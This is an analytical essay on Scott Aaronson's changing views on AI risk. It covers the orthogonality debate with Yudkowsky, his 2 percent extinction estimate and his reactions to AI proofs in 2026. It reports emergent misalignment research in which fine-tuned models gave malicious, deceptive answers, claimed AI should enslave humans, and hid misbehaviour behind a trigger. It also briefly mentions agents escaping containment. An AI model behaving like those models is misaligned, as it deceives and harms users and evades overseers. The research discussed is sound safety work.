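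Dankane has the stronger argument. If armchair reasoning reveals almost nothing about future AI, it can't do much to lower the probability of doom. It also can't do much to raise that probability to near-certainty, which is a problem for Yudkowsky. That leaves Aaronson and Yudkowsky disagreeing about what to assume in the absence of evidence. Lattice wanted to treat the Orthogonality Thesis as the null hypothesis, so that anyone who connects intelligence with morality has to prove the connection. That is a sensible rule for a safety engineer, but it doesn't show that the thesis is true or how often it will matter in practice.

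Yudkowsky discussed the essay again two months later, for about eight minutes, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), an EconTalk interview with the economist Russ Roberts. Ted, the reader who told Aaronson about the interview, didn't think Yudkowsky had summarised Aaronson's argument quite fairly, but attributed this partly to the lack of time.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments reported in February 2025 bear on Aaronson's remark about "the same package". In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. When asked whether it was aligned with human values, the fine-tuned model answered "No". The researchers had found this effect by accident while studying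 whether models can describe behaviour they have learned.

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on a chosen set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, and the original GPT-4o never did. Examples in the abstract, which Willison (2025) reproduced, include malicious advice, deception and the assertion that AI should enslave humans. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the co-author Owain Evans, adds a story about travelling back in time to kill Einstein in his crib. The intention behind the flawed code seems to matter, because the broad misalignment didn't appear when Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class.

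Aaronson, who had taught Evans in 2011, called this the most surprising and important discovery so far in alignment research. Nobody had told the models to be evil in general, and experts the team polled beforehand had said such a result would be extremely surprising. In his post *The Evil Vector*, Aaronson suggests that the fine-tuning shifted the models along a single good-versus-evil direction among their concepts. Yudkowsky tweeted that the result was "possibly" the best alignment news he had heard all year, but went on to explain why he still thought everyone would die.

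Soligo went looking for that direction in a model with 14 billion parameters. A model of this kind passes a list of numbers, here 5,120 of them, from layer to layer as it works. Soligo (2025) compared the lists recorded during misaligned answers with those recorded during aligned ones. In symbols, the difference between the averages is a vector

$$v=\bar h_{\text{misaligned}}-\bar h_{\text{aligned}}.$$

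Adding a multiple of $v$ to an ordinary model's activations while it was answering made it misbehave, and removing that direction from a misaligned model's activations made it behave well again.

One of Aaronson's readers guessed that the fine-tuning had undone the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a polite assistant. But Evans reported in a talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, that base models, which haven't had that later training, show the effect too, and more strongly when tested in the same way. Another reader, Fulmenius, suggested that becoming generally evil is the simplest way for a model to start writing bad code, because being evil in only one respect would take more adjustments. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. They tried different training schedules and found no strong runs in which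 a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that the misalignment was uneven across questions, so describing it with a single scale from good to evil is too simple.

Aaronson doesn't mention the Orthogonality Thesis or his 2023 essay in the post, but the results clearly bear on both. They support him in one respect, because the models had picked up a broad sense of what people consider good or evil as a by-product of learning from human writing, much as he had told Yudkowsky he expected. A mind made this way therefore doesn't start from a random point in the space of possible goals.

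The emergent misalignment results also favour Yudkowsky in one respect. Aaronson had supposed that separating intelligence from good goals takes effort, but training on 6,000 examples of bad code went a long way towards separating them by accident. Aaronson concluded that both evil and good AIs are easier to build than many people had imagined. He also warned that calling this evidence for moral realism would overstate the case. The models had learned what counts as good in their training text, and they had learned to play good and evil characters, which isn't the same as being good or evil. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that the evil was theatrical. He called the models "antinormative" because they did whatever would sound worst at that moment, with no strategy, which presumably makes them easier to catch than a machine with a plan.

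One reader of *The Evil Vector* hoped that the finding would at least make it hard to hide bad behaviour inside a model that seems good. Betley and colleagues had already tested something close to this, with discouraging results. They trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and the models gave misaligned answers with the trigger but seemed fine without it.

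None of these experiments measures how closely intelligence and good goals are linked, because none of them varied intelligence. The same model, with much the same knowledge of the world, behaved decently or viciously depending on a little extra training. Near the end of the 2023 thread, Jeff Starr had proposed a more direct test. He suggested that if Aaronson was right, GPT-5 should need less fine-tuning than GPT-4 to stop it from producing hurtful speech, assuming the same initial training data. But a more intelligent model might also need less fine-tuning simply because it learned faster what its trainers wanted, even if it was deceptive.

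## How likely did he think catastrophe was, and what does he say now?

Near the end of the March 2023 essay, Aaronson gave a probability of "around 2%" that the race to build generative AI will play a central causal role in human extinction. Critics have since treated this as his p(doom), shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. It is close to that, but he warned that his answer depended crucially on how one phrased the question.

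He thought catastrophe from all causes was much more likely. Even before AI, he wrote, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2 percent, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change, collapsing ecosystems or something else, and AI had certainly not lowered it. He also expected AI to be involved in any such catastrophe, simply because it would soon be part of everything people do. But he doubted that it would be the only cause worth talking about. He compared this to Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which may have won Donald Trump the 2016 election, though most people wouldn't call it the main reason for his rise. He imagined survivors around a fire, still arguing about how far AI was to blame. (If there are survivors, humanity isn't extinct, so the scene fits his larger figure better than the 2 percent.)

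He gave the number because Zvi Mowshowitz had asked him why he thought the danger was "merely" 2 percent. Aaronson hadn't said that he did. Two weeks earlier he had put his Faust parameter, the risk he would accept, at perhaps 0.02, and some readers took this as a forecast. Someone who would accept a 2 percent risk should want the research stopped if they think the real risk is 30 percent, but should be happy to continue if they think it is 0.1 percent. Aaronson explained that the earlier figure was not a forecast, then gave 2 percent as his actual forecast, which was also the most risk he had said he would accept.

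### Proceeding "with extreme caution"

Aaronson gave a similar probability, "maybe even a higher one", to the AI race playing a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured proceeding with the research, but "with extreme caution". He also endorsed a recent statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about planning for artificial general intelligence, and hoped that society would hold the company to it.

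These numbers support his conclusion less than they seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 10 percent chance of extinction without AI, and that the AI race removes two percentage points of that risk but adds two others. The total is still 10 percent, which fits his remark that AI hasn't lowered the overall danger. But in that case AI doesn't improve humanity's chance of survival, so the case for proceeding has to rest on other benefits it might bring. If AI were more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, the total should have fallen, unless AI also makes the other dangers worse. He mentioned the uncertainty and volatility that AI might cause, but he didn't say how much risk they added.

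The first commenter, Shmi, asked what counted as extreme caution, as opposed to the regular kind. Aaronson replied that it was all relative: his extreme caution might look like "reckless abandon" to Yudkowsky, but he hoped it was at least similar to what Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, would consider regular caution. This shows where he stands relative to others in the debate, but it doesn't establish what a company may or may not do. Any laboratory could carry on as before and say that it was being extremely cautious. Late in the thread, John Baez, a mathematical physicist, objected that nobody was going to be cautious. If Baez was right, Aaronson had approved a policy that nobody would follow, and he needed to say whether he would still proceed without the caution.

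Dankane objected that one species can't justify 98 percent confidence, but conceded that someone pessimistic enough about other dangers might still think AI more likely to save civilisation than to destroy it. That comparison doesn't imply that either chance is small.

Part of the answer to dankane is that Aaronson had assumed superintelligence for the sake of argument and wasn't sure it would ever arrive. ZX-81, a commenter who had worked in the field for thirty years, asked how models trained on human knowledge could go beyond it. Aaronson thought it entirely plausible that they couldn't. But for most of his career he had also thought it plausible that such methods would never reach even human level, and after the "dramatic collapse" of that belief he would not give an opinion on whether they could go further.

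If $S$ is the arrival of superintelligence, and if nothing less than superintelligence could cause extinction, then

$$P(\text{extinction by AI})=P(S)\times P(\text{extinction by AI}\mid S).$$

Aaronson never said how much of his 98 percent confidence came from doubt that superintelligence would be built and how much from hopes about its goals. To use invented figures, a 20 percent chance that it is built and a 10 percent chance that, if built, it kills everyone would give his 2 percent, and most of the confidence would come from doubt about the technology. The split matters for what came later, because someone who started with those figures and became 90 percent sure of superintelligence would have to raise the 2 percent to 9, even with the same opinions about AI's goals.

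### A number to annoy everyone

Nine months later, in *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson jokingly explained how he had arrived at his estimate. He said his "rigorous Bayesian methodology" was to take the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends might consider sane, about 50 percent, and what his other friends might, about 0.1 percent if they would entertain the question at all, so that both camps would sneer at him equally.

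The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and here it is

$$\sqrt{0.5\times 0.001}\approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percent. It is about 22 times smaller than the rationalists' number and 22 times larger than everyone else's, so in that sense the sneering really should be equal. The ordinary average of the two is about 25 percent. The gap is so wide because a geometric mean is very sensitive to the smaller number. If the sceptical friends had said 0.01 percent, Aaronson's figure would have dropped to 0.7 percent, while the ordinary average would have stayed at 25. The method also gives a different answer if one applies it to survival instead of doom. The geometric mean of 50 percent and 99.9 percent is about 71 percent, which leaves a 29 percent chance of doom.

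The joke is probably a fair account of how much the number was worth, though it would be silly to judge it as a forecast. In the March essay, Aaronson had already said that any justification he gave might rest only on other subjective probabilities, which would end in "made-up numbers". He said in December that he had mainly wanted to make people less confident that they knew what should count as AI doom.

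He also described the 2 percent differently this time. He wrote that he had once given it to the "classic AGI-doom paperclip-maximizer-like scenario", and that he put a "much higher" probability on an existential catastrophe in which AI was somehow causally involved. The March wording was broader than the paperclip scenario. It could include, for example, a nuclear war set off by competing AI companies, where the race played a central part in extinction but no machine pursued a strange goal. Anyone quoting the 2 percent therefore has to choose between his two definitions. He imagined the Internet on humanity's last day, full of articles with titles such as "Don't Blame AI, Blame Capitalism".

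### What he had been wrong about

Aaronson wrote the December post because some rationalists were ridiculing him for a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky. In that conversation, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. In the post, he called this wrong. He added in his defence that Yudkowsky hadn't expected neural networks to improve so much simply by getting bigger either, and that he himself still knew of no principle by which he should have predicted it.

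Aaronson thought his mistake was to place the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, while believing he was being radically uncertain. He compared this to the world's mistake about COVID in early 2020, and concluded that ignorance is never an excuse to assume, in practice, that everything will stay basically the same.

That is a good lesson, and it counts against his own 2 percent. The 0.1 percent in the derivation comes from people who would hardly consider the question, which is the attitude he had just criticised in himself. Because he took a geometric mean, their low estimate greatly reduces the result. He partly recognised an alternative, which was to admit that he was no forecaster and stop letting people talk him into predictions.

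Mark Srednicki, the first commenter, told Aaronson that his 2009 position was still correct. Srednicki had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close. His benchmark was an AI that could find the elementary proof of the prime number theorem, a basic result about how common primes are, and he noted that ChatGPT hadn't even learned to multiply. Less than three years later, an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much sharper statement about the primes.

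### From the pause letter to the scream

Aaronson's opinions about AI's abilities have changed far more than his stated opinions about the danger or about policy.

| | How capable | How dangerous | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Perhaps superhuman, perhaps not | About 2 percent for extinction centrally caused by the AI race | Proceed with extreme caution |
| December 2023 | Certain to be a central force in people's lives | "Much higher" for any catastrophe involving AI | No proposal |
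| After leaving OpenAI in 2024 | | | Pass California's safety bill |
| September 2026 | Singularity "already started" | Enormous uncertainty | Admit that it is happening |
| November 2026 | Proof of P ≠ NP "not far" | Hopes "we'll get lucky" | Work for a liveable world |

Later in March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Aaronson replied in the post *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, in which he wanted any shutdown to have "a coherent reason". He asked why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether the same argument would have stopped the printing press. He objected to the reasons given for the pause, but the post's title does not rule out a shutdown.

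He stayed at OpenAI for two years and belonged to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. After he left in 2024, he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, according to *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu about his change of mind. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. Supporting the bill was a more definite position than "extreme caution", because a court can tell whether a company has a safety plan.

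By 2026 Aaronson was writing about fear differently. In February he hosted Nate Soares, who had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and said that his terrified friends were "probably correct to be terrified". In 2023, when friends like these asked why he wasn't terrified, he had answered with an account of his childhood. He reviewed the documentary *The AI Doc* in March and published a post called *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* in May.

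On 15 September 2026 he went further in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). He recalls that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to say an AI takeover would at least come with warnings: AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and AIs would solve major mathematical problems, even the million-dollar Millennium Problems. That would be the time to panic. Aaronson says his present position, which he writes out as a scream of capital A's, is merely the sceptical position of 2006 updated for what has happened since.

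A week earlier, news had broken of a solution to one of the Millennium Problems, the question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a smooth start. They can, at least when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and both people and AI made crucial contributions to showing this. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing to produce a 166-page solution, which Aaronson thought probably no human had yet read and understood. He didn't expect that anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem.

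He concludes that the singularity, which he used to think remote, "has already started" but is "wildly unevenly distributed". His test is whether he would have agreed twenty years ago, if sent the past few weeks' news, that it looked like the start of a singularity. He says yes, with "no backsies". This is a fair way to stop people from raising the standard each time a machine meets it, and with it he applies the lesson of December 2023 to himself.

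By his own account, though, the list of warnings is incomplete as evidence of catastrophe. He had noted in August that the escaping agents had no strange goals of their own. Strange goals are the item on the sceptics' list that matters most to the claim that AI will kill everyone, and solving a problem about fluids is little evidence about them. The news is much better evidence of what AI can do. It is also relevant to what Aaronson had told Filan, that AI's abilities reaching an agreed danger level could be a reason to halt. The sceptics' old list was something like such an agreement, but it specified only when to panic, and nobody had settled what to do next.

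Aaronson concedes in the post that, by any fair accounting, he was wrong and Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in their lifetimes. He doesn't say that Yudkowsky was right about how it will end. He sees enormous uncertainty about the rest of our lives, but says they will mostly revolve around AI and how well people direct its power "toward human flourishing".

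### October and November 2026

Aaronson announced a new course at his university on the theory of AI alignment. Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find answers even slightly better than those a standard method gives. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he reports that their nine-year-old son told her she had "got cooked". She found the AI's paper almost unreadable without help from another AI, and described part of the construction as "alien craziness". But she also thought people could learn a lot from the aliens, which is close to the attitude her husband had recommended in 2023.

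A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17.4 million lines long, followed on 20 November. The hypothesis had been one of Aaronson's examples when he defined the Faust parameter, so the proof fulfilled part of his bargain. But the bargain was for everyone to learn the answers, and in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), he guesses that mathematicians will need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

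In the same post, he says that when his wife wanted to fix a water leak, he told her that many of the smartest people he knew expected "the end of the entire known world" in 12 to 18 months. She said they should still fix the leak. He doesn't say whether he shares their forecast.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in Aaronson's field, is roughly the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he says the news has raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent. He gives no such figure for humanity's survival, but he prays that "this terrifying rollercoaster" ends in a world that he and his children will be glad to live in.

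On 25 November, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that the past week was very much how he had always imagined a singularity beginning. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for the corner of the world that deals with hard mathematical problems. He also mentioned nanobots, which he had used in 2023 to describe the scenario he didn't believe in. When his wife had a sneezing fit at dinner, he told her he hoped it wasn't a swarm of them, or that if it was, they were the friendly kind.

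The most definite danger in that post is to cryptography. Aaronson expected some of the new algorithms to break systems now in use, and several reliable sources had made him "virtually certain" that the AI labs were already holding at least one major result of this kind. He wouldn't repeat the details because he couldn't verify them. People could misuse such a result whatever the goals of the AI that found it, and this kind of misuse had been his main near-term worry in 2023.

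He doesn't appear to have replaced the 2 percent with a new number or withdrawn the 2023 essay's arguments about intelligence and goals, and he doesn't call for a pause in his November posts. But he no longer doubts that AI would ever become so capable, and the 2 percent presumably depended partly on that doubt.
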